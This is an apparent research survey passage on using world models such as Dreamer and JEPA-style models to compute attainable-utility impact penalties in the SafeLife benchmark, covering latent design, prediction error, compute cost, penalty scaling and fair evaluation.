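The main example is the Dreamer line of agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer 3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its model repeats four operations at every time step t.

1. A recurrent network updates a memory from the previous memory, latents and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
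2. A predictor guesses the new latents from hₜ alone, before the model has seen the new image.
3. The encoder computes the actual latents zₜ from hₜ and the image.
4. From hₜ and zₜ, small networks called heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder rebuilds the image.

Training reduces the errors of the heads and the decoder, as well as the difference between the predicted and actual latents. To simulate a future, the model skips the encoder and feeds its predicted latents back into the memory. Given five images of a maze and a list of actions, Dreamer 3 could predict the next 45 images. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latents, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss. This suits AUP, which needs latents that describe more than the task.

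Dreamer 4, the newest version that Hafner lists, separates the stages more cleanly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train an autoencoder on video and freeze it. They then train a transformer to predict the next frame's latents from the actions and up to 192 earlier frames, and add the reward and policy heads last. The model learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. People playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. An agent trained entirely inside the model found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes of the real game. However, the model generates experience more slowly than earlier versions, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

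Other models drop the decoder. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, keep the rest of Dreamer 3 but replace the reconstruction loss with

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between entry i of a projection of the model's state and entry j of the encoder's output. The loss is lowest when each entry of the projection tracks its own counterpart and nothing else. Constant entries would correlate with nothing, so the first sum discourages collapse.

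### Rewards that remember

The designer can define an auxiliary reward on z, which mostly describes the current view, or include the memory h. Memory matters when the agent's best policy leads it away from something it has damaged. Suppose an intact green block adds 1 to the auxiliary reward at each step and the agent will walk out of sight of it after 12 steps. With γ = 0.97, destroying the block changes the auxiliary value by

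without memory: 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97¹² = 9.9

with perfect memory: 0.97 + 0.97² + … = 32.3

An ordinary encoder gives the smaller figure because its only input is the current image. In practice, a world model's memory is imperfect too. Morihira and colleagues train on recorded sequences of 64 steps, which does little to encourage the model to retain information for longer. Dreamer 4's context covers only 9.6 seconds.

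The latent h carries memory, but it also depends directly on the last action, so a reward built on h can change when the agent acts even if nothing in the environment changes. The penalty would then discourage harmless actions. Using z alone avoids most of this problem but loses most of the memory.

The format of the latents also affects the scale of the reward. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) uses a configuration common in Dreamer-style models, in which the latents for an image form 32 groups of 32 entries. One entry in each group is 1 and the others are 0. With random weights between 0 and 1, the reward averages 16 in every state, which adds a constant of about 533 to each auxiliary Q-value at γ = 0.97. Weights with a mean of zero avoid this, as they did for the random projection. But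 a small change in the image can switch an entry from 0 to 1, so the reward may jump between similar states.

### Learning auxiliary Q-functions in imagination

In Dreamer 3, an actor network chooses actions in imagined sequences of 16 steps, and a critic network learns the value of each state under the actor's policy. Both could learn an auxiliary reward in the same way:

1. Train the world model on recorded experience and freeze it.
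2. Draw the weights that define the auxiliary reward.
3. Start from a recorded state, let the actor choose actions, and let the model imagine the next 16 sets of latents. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of these latents, so it needs no reward head.
4. Update the critic and the actor, then repeat from another recorded state.

The critic estimates the value of a state, V, not of an action. A world model makes the change that Turner and colleagues made to PPO unnecessary, because it can predict the state after the action and the state after the no-op. The change for one auxiliary reward is then

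γ · |V(state after the action) − V(state after the no-op)|

If the next state is random, the agent should average V over several predictions before it takes the absolute value.

Training on imagined sequences still requires an accurate critic. For a constant reward at γ = 0.97, 61% of the value lies more than 16 steps ahead, and only the critic's own estimate covers that part. At Dreamer 3's γ of 0.997, the share is 95%.

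An agent with a world model needs fewer real steps mainly because it can reuse the model for many auxiliary rewards. The SafeLife agent took a million real steps to learn one auxiliary Q-function. With a world model, each further reward needs more computing but no more real steps. Dreamer 4 already handles 20 Minecraft tasks with one set of heads, which receive the task as an extra input. A similar network could receive an auxiliary reward's weights instead, as the networks for successor features do. But the model's errors would affect every auxiliary Q-function. If the model never predicts that a vase can break, adding more rewards will not reveal the damage.

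### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A world model can also run the same look-ahead comparison as the gridworld agent, starting from a single state. This helps with delayed damage that the agent could prevent but won't.

Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which a vase is intact, with γ = 0.9. The agent bumps a table, and the vase will roll off in five steps unless the agent catches it. The best policy for the auxiliary reward catches the vase, so its attainable value is 10 with or without the bump, and one-step AUP gives no penalty. But the agent is pursuing its task and will probably not stop to catch the vase. If we use the model to simulate the bump followed by eight no-ops, the vase is broken at the end. The attainable auxiliary value is then 0, compared with 10 if the agent had waited instead of bumping the table, so the penalty reflects the full loss. In SafeLife,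 the same comparison could detect that a disturbed pattern will spread into its neighbours several steps later.

However, Lindner and colleagues point out that waiting after the action can also misrepresent its effects. If an agent jumps and then does nothing, it cannot prepare for its landing. An agent carrying a vase safely across a room might appear to drop it. They suggest other rules for choosing the imagined actions, such as following the agent's current policy. This seems more realistic, but the penalty might then count damage from later actions against the present one.

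Two recent designs come close to the comparison AUP needs. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts several imagined action sequences from one shared history and trains the latents to preserve the differences between their outcomes. *Dueling World Models* (2026) splits the predictor into a part that depends on the action and a part for what would have happened anyway. An AUP designer could use the action-dependent part to keep unrelated changes out of the comparison, though neither paper includes an impact penalty.

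Random changes would be a problem in levels with spawners, because the model would generate different growth in each future even if the agent waited in both. If the auxiliary value at the end varies with a standard deviation of 3, comparing one sample of each future gives an average false penalty of 3.4. Averaging 100 samples of each reduces it to 0.34 but takes 100 times as much computation. Using the same random numbers for both futures should also help, at least until an early difference changes what follows.

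### Objects the latents leave out

Like autoencoders, world models trained by reconstruction tend to represent small objects poorly. Zhang and colleagues show this in Hollow Knight, a visually complex video game. Their baseline, STORM, reconstructed the background accurately but missed the player's character and the boss it was fighting. They fixed much of this by marking the important objects in 6 to 12 frames per game and adding object features from a pretrained video segmentation network.

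| Atari games | STORM | With object features |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 games | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| 13 games where the network could detect every relevant object | 147.7% | 186.2% |
| The other 13 | 80.8% | 83.4% |

The scores are averages on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. The same addition raised Dreamer 3's score from 106.6% to 119.4%.

This approach suits AUP poorly because someone has to choose the objects. Marking every object would avoid that choice, but SafeLife contains many identical cells, and the segmentation networks have trouble telling duplicates apart. Zhang and colleagues also report that the object features represent walls poorly, which would weaken the penalty for lost access.

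Removing the decoder is more promising for small objects. Morihira and colleagues built a test from five simulated control tasks by shrinking the objects that mattered, for example a ball to a twelfth of its original size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, clearly outperformed Dreamer 3 and the other baselines on these tasks and was about as good as them on standard tasks. Randomly shifting the training images, a common way to train decoder-free models, made it perform much worse on the small objects.

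A likely reason for this success is that the loss puts every entry on the same scale, so an entry that tracks a tiny ball counts as much as one that tracks the background. But the ball was also essential to the task, and the reward and value losses helped shape the latents. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would keep a small object unrelated to the reward.

Hegde, Popov and colleagues come closer to testing this in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026). They added moving objects that the robot could not affect, and used linear probes to measure how well each model's latents recorded them. In the block-pushing task PushT, these distractors were a painted dot and bar. In the robot-arm tasks, they were two wobbling boxes larger than the objects the arm had to handle. For four of the six tasks, the table gives the share of the distractors' variation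 that the probes explained.

| Model | Learns from | PushT | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | reconstruction, together with the dynamics | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| RecWAM | an autoencoder trained beforehand | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| LeWM | predicting latents, no decoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LeWAM | predicting latents and actions, no decoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

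Hegde and colleagues count low scores as a success because a robot that ignores distractors has less to learn, but for an impact penalty, low scores are a bad sign. LeWAM's latents explained 90% of the variation in the robot and the task object in Square, yet the probes found no trace of two large boxes in the same scene. Dreamer's scores show that having a decoder doesn't guarantee that the latents capture such objects. RecWAM did best, which favours finishing the autoencoder's training before the model learns any dynamics, as in Dreamer 4. But RecWAM also represents each image with a set of tokens, which may simply leave more room for detail.

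These distractors could not be damaged, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a vase, but the two can look alike in an agent's recordings. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the latents into parts the agent can and cannot control, and assumes that distractors belong to the part it cannot control. In principle, controllability is a good criterion for AUP, because an agent can only damage what it can affect. But a vase that nobody touches in the recordings looks uncontrollable, so a penalty that used only the controllable part would miss it.

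Dropping the decoder also makes such omissions harder to see. One remedy is to train a separate decoder afterwards, only for inspection, as *RoboJEPA* (2026) does. A designer could then check whether vases vanish from the imagined images, and pixel errors still wouldn't shape the latents.

### How errors grow

In a long imagined future, each prediction starts from the previous one, including its error. If every step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total after H steps is at most

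ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01, the limit after 50 steps is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason many methods keep imagined sequences short. SafeLife is a hard case because its dynamics are chaotic.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) separates these errors from the encoder's by decoding an object's position from both the predicted latents and the latents of the true future frame. With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, the position error grew from 9.5 mm after one step to 29.7 mm after ten when decoded from the predicted latents, but only from 8.1 to 9.1 mm when decoded from those of the true frames, so nearly all of the growth came from the dynamics model. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), which models computer screens, a quality score fell from 70.71 after one step to 48.84 after ten.

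Better training can reduce the error that builds up over long predictions. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100-step robot recordings through several models. A model in the style of LeWM began to deviate substantially from the recordings at step 50, mostly on long tasks, while a model trained to reduce accumulated error stayed closer to them. The paper's agents also learned better policies from 50 imagined steps than from 10 or 25. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) controls error growth by normalizing the network's hidden features and training 100 models instead of the usual handful.

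AUP benefits a little from comparing two futures, because errors that appear in both cancel. But it is still vulnerable to model errors because the actor for an auxiliary reward looks for the best future inside the model, including futures that exist only because the model is wrong. Hegde and colleagues saw robots fail for this reason when the search over actions was unrestricted. For an impact penalty, the most harmful error would be predicting that broken things repair themselves.

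Suppose breaking a vase should lower an auxiliary value by 32.3, with γ = 0.97. If the model has a 1% chance per step of wrongly restoring the vase, the loss shrinks to 24.4. At 5%, it shrinks to 12.4, and the agent receives less than half of the correct penalty.

Dreamer 4 has shown a related fault, with items in the player's inventory sometimes changing over time. Its limited memory could also cause a systematic error, letting an auxiliary policy "repair" a broken vase by looking away for 192 frames and then looking back. By then the model has to fill in the room from what rooms usually look like, and most vases in its training videos are probably intact. At γ = 0.997, the false repair would cut the measured loss to about 44% of its true size.

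Hegde and colleagues reduced such exploitation by searching only among actions similar to those in human demonstrations. Dreamer 4 also keeps its policy close to recorded behaviour. For AUP, this restriction brings back a form of the fixed-policy problem seen with successor features. Training several models and checking where their predictions differ avoids the restriction but can miss a mistake that all the models share.

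### Rare damage

A world model can predict an accident only if its training has prepared it for one. Hafner and colleagues found that a version of Dreamer 4 trained only on Minecraft's ordinary world predicted poorly when it started in the Nether, a region of lava and red rock. Adding videos of the Nether and another unfamiliar region helped greatly, even without a record of the players' actions. On one measure of image accuracy, this gave 76% of the improvement gained by including all the actions. Designers could therefore try adding videos of breakages to the training data without recording which action caused each one.

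Too many videos of breakages in the training data could make the model predict damage from harmless actions. Hafner and colleagues avoided a similar bias in Dreamer 4 by training its dynamics only on evenly sampled recordings, because extra examples of success would have made its predictions too optimistic.

Model size may matter too. In *RoboJEPA*, the predictions blurred away contact between a robot's gripper and an object unless the model was large enough, so a penalty based on a small model might miss a collision even if the recordings contained many.

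In safe control, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared 512 recorded driving sequences with a world model's predictions and found that the model overestimated rare failures such as collisions and leaving the road, which is the opposite of blurring damage away. But its designers had included these failures in the reward, so they explicitly trained the model to predict them. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model would register a harm that nobody had specified.

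SafeLife would be a good place to test this, because experimenters can copy a level and run both futures exactly. They could compute the penalty first from the encoder's latents for the true futures, then from the latents the model predicts. If the penalty protects green patterns only when computed from the true futures, the dynamics model is at fault. If it fails in both cases, the designer should check the latents and the critic first.

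## What does each family cost, and how can they be compared fairly?

Only the random projection and the autoencoder have measured compute times, and they differ by half a GPU-hour per run. Training an encoder takes little compute compared with learning many auxiliary Q-functions or searching for a good penalty strength. A fair comparison also has to give every encoder's penalty a similar strength.

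### What the 2020 study measured

Turner and colleagues report the GPU time for one run of each SafeLife agent.

| Agent | GPU-hours | Main steps in a standard run |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6 | 5 million on the task |
| PPO with a state-change penalty | 6 | 5 million on the task |
| AUP, random projection | 7.5 | 1 million for the auxiliary Q-function, 4 million on the task |
| AUP, autoencoder | 8 | 0.1 million for images, 1 million for the Q-function, 3.9 million on the task |
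| DQN | 16 | 5 million on the task |

Every agent took five million steps, so AUP's extra time does not come from extra steps. Turner and colleagues attribute it to preprocessing. The auxiliary rewards used rendered game screens, while all other training used SafeLife's internal grid. An encoder that read the grid directly might save much of this time, and it would also keep the colour information that greyscale images lose. The runs used two types of graphics card, so the half-hour difference between the encoders may be partly due to hardware.

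The search for good settings covered 22 AUP settings with 15 runs each. At 8 GPU-hours per run, that comes to roughly 2,600 GPU-hours.

### How the cost grows with more rewards

With n separately trained auxiliary rewards, the SafeLife procedure takes

0.1 + n + 3.9 = n + 4 million steps

One reward therefore takes 5 million steps, and eight take 12 million. At the autoencoder agent's average of 1.6 GPU-hours per million steps, eight rewards would need about 19 GPU-hours. This estimate leaves out the extra time to evaluate eight Q-networks instead of one during the final stage.

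Each reward needs its own million steps because PPO learns only from actions that its current policy has just taken. Turner and colleagues suggest off-policy learning, in which an agent learns from experience that another policy collected. The agent could then learn all its auxiliary Q-functions from the same steps. But DQN, an off-policy method, used about 2.7 times as much GPU time per step as PPO, so taking fewer steps might not reduce the total computation.

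A shared successor-feature network or a world model would need a fixed number of steps instead of n million. Nobody seems to have measured that number in SafeLife, so the table uses illustrative values of 3 million steps for the successor features and 5 million for the world model.

| How the agent learns auxiliary values | 1 reward | 8 rewards | 32 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-functions | 5 million | 12 million | 36 million |
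| Shared successor features (assumed) | 7 million | 7 million | 7 million |
| World model (assumed) | 8.9 million | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |

On these assumptions, the shared network saves steps with at least four rewards, and the world model with at least five. Step counts from other environments are only a rough guide. In the tests by Jeen and colleagues, 100,000 recorded steps were too few for reliable values, so a shared network would probably need more. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft, or about 183 million frames at 20 per second. SafeLife has much simpler images and rules, so a model of it should need far fewer frames.

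Real steps are also unusually fast in SafeLife. According to Wainwright and Eckersley, an agent can take thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, so a million steps need less than 17 minutes of simulation. Imagined steps could easily be slower. Needing fewer real steps, thanks to a world model, would matter more for a physical robot, which can't collect experience faster than real time.

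### Why the same λ can give different penalties

Suppose two encoders lead to the following changes in auxiliary value.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Change from a harmless step | 0.5 | 10 |
| Change from destroying a green block | 4 | 40 |
| Penalty for a harmless step at λ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Penalty for destroying the block at λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Encoder A separates damage from movement better than encoder B does. The penalty for destroying the block is eight times the penalty for a harmless step with A, but only four times with B. B can still look safer because an agent that walks five steps to earn 3 points for a new cell loses 5 points in penalties, so it will probably stand still and cause no side effects.

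A fair comparison would divide each encoder's penalty by its typical value for a harmless step. A harmless step then has a penalty of 1 with either encoder, while destroying the block has a penalty of 8 with A and 4 with B. At λ = 0.05, a harmless step lowers the reward by 0.05 with either encoder, and destroying the block lowers it by 0.4 with A and 0.2 with B.

In their gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues offer two ways to rescale the penalty. The one they used, dividing by the agent's total ability, requires positive rewards, but rewards based on latents can be negative. If the total were −10, a change of 2 would give a penalty of −0.2, so the agent would earn reward for having an impact. Adding a constant to the reward also changes the penalty, even though the agent's goal stays the same. If the total is 10, a change of 2 gives a penalty of 0.2. Adding 1 to the reward at every step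 raises the total to 43.3 at γ = 0.97 and cuts the penalty to 0.046.

Their alternative, dividing by the penalty for a mild action, avoids both problems. For SafeLife, the divisor could be the median penalty over several thousand steps across empty ground. Researchers should check for collapse first, because a collapsed encoder has a divisor near zero, which would turn tiny errors into large penalties.

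Auxiliary rewards with the same variance can still produce very different penalties, because the penalty also depends on how long a change in the reward lasts. At γ = 0.97, a change of 1 in the reward adds up to about 33 if it is permanent but only about 1 if it lasts a single step.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the best policy unchanged. SafeLife gives 3 points for a new cell but 1 for removing a red one, so the same λ makes the penalty larger relative to the reward on prune tasks.

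Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, use a simpler normalisation in gridworlds. Their agents learn skills that each change one variable, such as whether the agent has picked up a tool, and are penalised for changing the others. They divide λ by each variable's range, so a count from 0 to 10 can't outweigh a yes-or-no fact. They still set λ to 10 for two learning algorithms and 2 for a third. In a test with 50 seeds, agents failed the task without the penalty, generally improved as λ rose, and did slightly worse when λ was too high. This is indirect evidence for AUP, because the penalty applied to known variables rather than learned values.

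### Choosing λ by one rule

Miret and colleagues found that their SafeLife results depended strongly on penalty strength for both SARL and the simple state-change penalty. The trade-offs were not linear, and policies with few side effects often completed little of the task. The researchers chose the settings by judgement and used the same ones on all four tasks. On the prune task with spawners, the agent with the state-change penalty caused very little damage but failed to solve the task. The researchers therefore call for curves that show the best available trade-offs between task performance and safety.

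Researchers could draw such a curve for each encoder by training agents at several values of λ. They could train the encoder and the auxiliary Q-function once and reuse them, so five values would take 1.1 + 5 × 3.9 = 20.6 million steps instead of 25 million.

Researchers who need a single λ can start with a high value and lower it until the agent does its task, as Turner and colleagues suggest in their gridworld paper. They might stop when each agent earns 90% of PPO's reward on a separate set of levels. This rule doesn't use the side-effect score, and all the agents then do about equally well on the task, so their side effects are easier to compare.

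Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the agent is acting:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore settles where about one step in ten is harmful.

They prove that the average harm over T steps is at most

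α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the safe default action. The proof assumes that this default causes no harm and that every other action has a penalty above zero. Overman and Bayati leave out any rescaling because λ adjusts itself, but the scale still affects how long this takes. With λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and λ̄ = 1, the bound exceeds the target by 0.011 after 1,000 steps. If the penalties were ten times smaller, λ̄ would be 10 and the excess would be 0.101.

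In a gridworld where eight species become more and less common with the seasons, an agent with an adjustable λ and one with a fixed λ both harmed a species on about 22.5% of steps. The agent with the adjustable λ earned 70 points, compared with 62 for the other. Its rate of harm also varied less between the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

The method needs someone to observe the harm. In SafeLife, using damage to green cells as ℓ would break the rule that the side-effect score is only for testing. A variant could raise λ when the agent earns more than 90% of PPO's reward and lower it when the agent earns less, but the proof would not apply to that variant.

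### Keeping everything else equal

| Part of the experiment | 2020 study | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | greyscale screens; no stored images for the projection | the same colour recordings for every encoder, with actions and level numbers |
| Latents | one by default | 16 for every encoder, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Reward weights | between 0 and 1 if there are several latents | normally distributed around 0 |
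| Auxiliary Q-function | 1 million steps | 1 million steps, plus a longer run as a check |
| Task training | 3.9 or 4 million steps | 3.9 million steps |
| Penalty scale | not adjusted | divided by the typical penalty for a harmless step |
| λ | up to 0.1, but possibly 0.001 for the projection | same reward-based rule for every encoder |

The recordings must keep frames in order because self-predictive encoders and world models learn from sequences. Sixteen latents is a reasonable starting point because that number worked well when the autoencoder's agent played a new level in every episode.

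### Is the encoder or the Q-function at fault?

An agent may destroy green patterns because its encoder misses them or because its auxiliary Q-function is poor. The 2020 study did not separate these causes, but researchers could do so in three stages.

Researchers would first train a probe to predict from the latents whether a pattern is alive, as in the Atari studies, and test it on new levels. They should probe for every cell type, because picking the encoder that scores best on green cells alone would tune the choice to the benchmark.

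The next step is to measure the penalty on deliberate damage. A block of four cells is a good test. If the agent destroys one cell, the gap has exactly three living neighbours, so the cell grows back once the agent moves away. If the agent destroys two, the other two have too few neighbours and die. A good penalty should therefore be small after the first cell and large after the second.

Researchers could stage many such cases and count how often permanent damage gets a higher penalty than a harmless step. An encoder that can't tell the two apart would score about 50%. The score doesn't depend on λ or the scale of the latents. Repeating the test with a Q-function trained for perhaps ten million steps would show whether more training helps.

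| Does the probe detect the damage? | Penalty after long Q-training | Penalty after 1 million steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | low | low | the encoder misses the damage |
| yes | low | low | the reward's weights or signs give the agent no reason to keep the pattern |
| yes | high | low | the Q-function needs more training |
| no | high | high | the damage cuts off access to something the latents do record |
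| yes | high | high | the penalty registers the damage |

In the last stage, researchers train agents with the penalty and measure their side effects. If the penalty registers the damage but the agent still causes it, λ may be too low or the agent may not have learned the task policy well. The staged test needs only the first 1.1 million steps, about 5% of the 20.6 million needed for a full curve, so researchers could screen all five families before training any agents on the task.

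### New levels and enough variety

Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark, from the organisation that developed the environment, has 100 fixed levels for each of three tasks. Agents train on other levels and then play each benchmark level ten times. The overall score is

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where reward and side effects are fractions and length is the number of steps. An agent that earns 90% of the reward in 400 steps and disrupts 10% of the existing patterns scores 62.5. One that earns 95% in 300 steps but disrupts 20% scores 48.75. The formula treats one percentage point of side effects as equal to about 2.7 points of reward, which is a judgement about priorities, so researchers should also report each part separately.

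The benchmark levels are 26 by 26 cells, so the agent's 25 by 25 window covers 92% of a level. A world model's memory would have little chance to help. Testing whether memory helps would require larger levels.

The number of different training sets matters more than the number of seeds if results depend mainly on the levels, as they seemed to for the autoencoder. Suppose the average side-effect score varies between curricula with a standard deviation of 3, and between seeds on the same curriculum with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the overall average is

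4 curricula with 5 seeds each: √(3²/4 + 2²/20) = 1.57

20 curricula with 1 seed each: √(3²/20 + 2²/20) = 0.81

Both designs use 20 runs, but the second has about half the uncertainty. Every encoder should use the same curricula, so that no encoder benefits from an easier set of levels.

### Averaging over possible objectives

The side-effect score covers only green cells. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, propose a broader measure, the delayed specification score. It assumes that the designer reveals the true objective only after the agent has been acting for a while. With a delay of ten steps, the score is the average over possible true rewards R of

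R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ⁹R(s₉) + γ¹⁰V_R(s₁₀)

where V_R is the attainable utility for R. An agent scores well if its first ten steps are useful and leave it able to pursue whatever objective the designer reveals.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an agent with no penalty in the "Options" and "Damage" gridworlds. They used three kinds of true objective: 1,000 random rewards, the intended reward (1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect), and the exact opposite of the intended reward.

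| AUP's advantage | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random rewards, share of cases where AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Opposite reward | −2 | −20 |

The attainable utility for a random reward is at most 250 here, so AUP's average advantage is modest. AUP did much better on the intended reward and lost little on its opposite, because an agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner later.

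The "Damage" result shows that the score depends heavily on which objectives researchers include. Bumping into the human made almost no difference to the average random objective, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two levels differed. To compare encoders, researchers should use one common list of objectives defined on SafeLife's internal grid. If each encoder's own latents defined the objectives, the score would miss the same damage that the penalty misses.

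In the theory, λ can also be read roughly as the odds that the designer reveals the objective at each step. If the probability of this is p, one version of the ideal reward subtracts p/(1 − p) times the average loss of attainable utility. A λ of 0.1 would then correspond to a p of about 0.09, with the designer revealing the objective after 11 steps on average. AUP differs from this ideal because it also penalizes gains and makes a new comparison with inaction at every step.

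Nobody seems to have calculated the score in SafeLife, which is too large for computing attainable utilities exactly. Researchers could approximate it by letting the penalized agent act for a few hundred steps, then handing the level to agents trained for other tasks, such as protecting yellow patterns or moving crates. Comparing these agents' rewards with what they earn in an untouched copy of the level would show how many options the first agent had preserved. Training one agent for each of ten tasks would take about 60 GPU-hours, at PPO's 6 GPU-hours per agent, and researchers could reuse these agents for every encoder.
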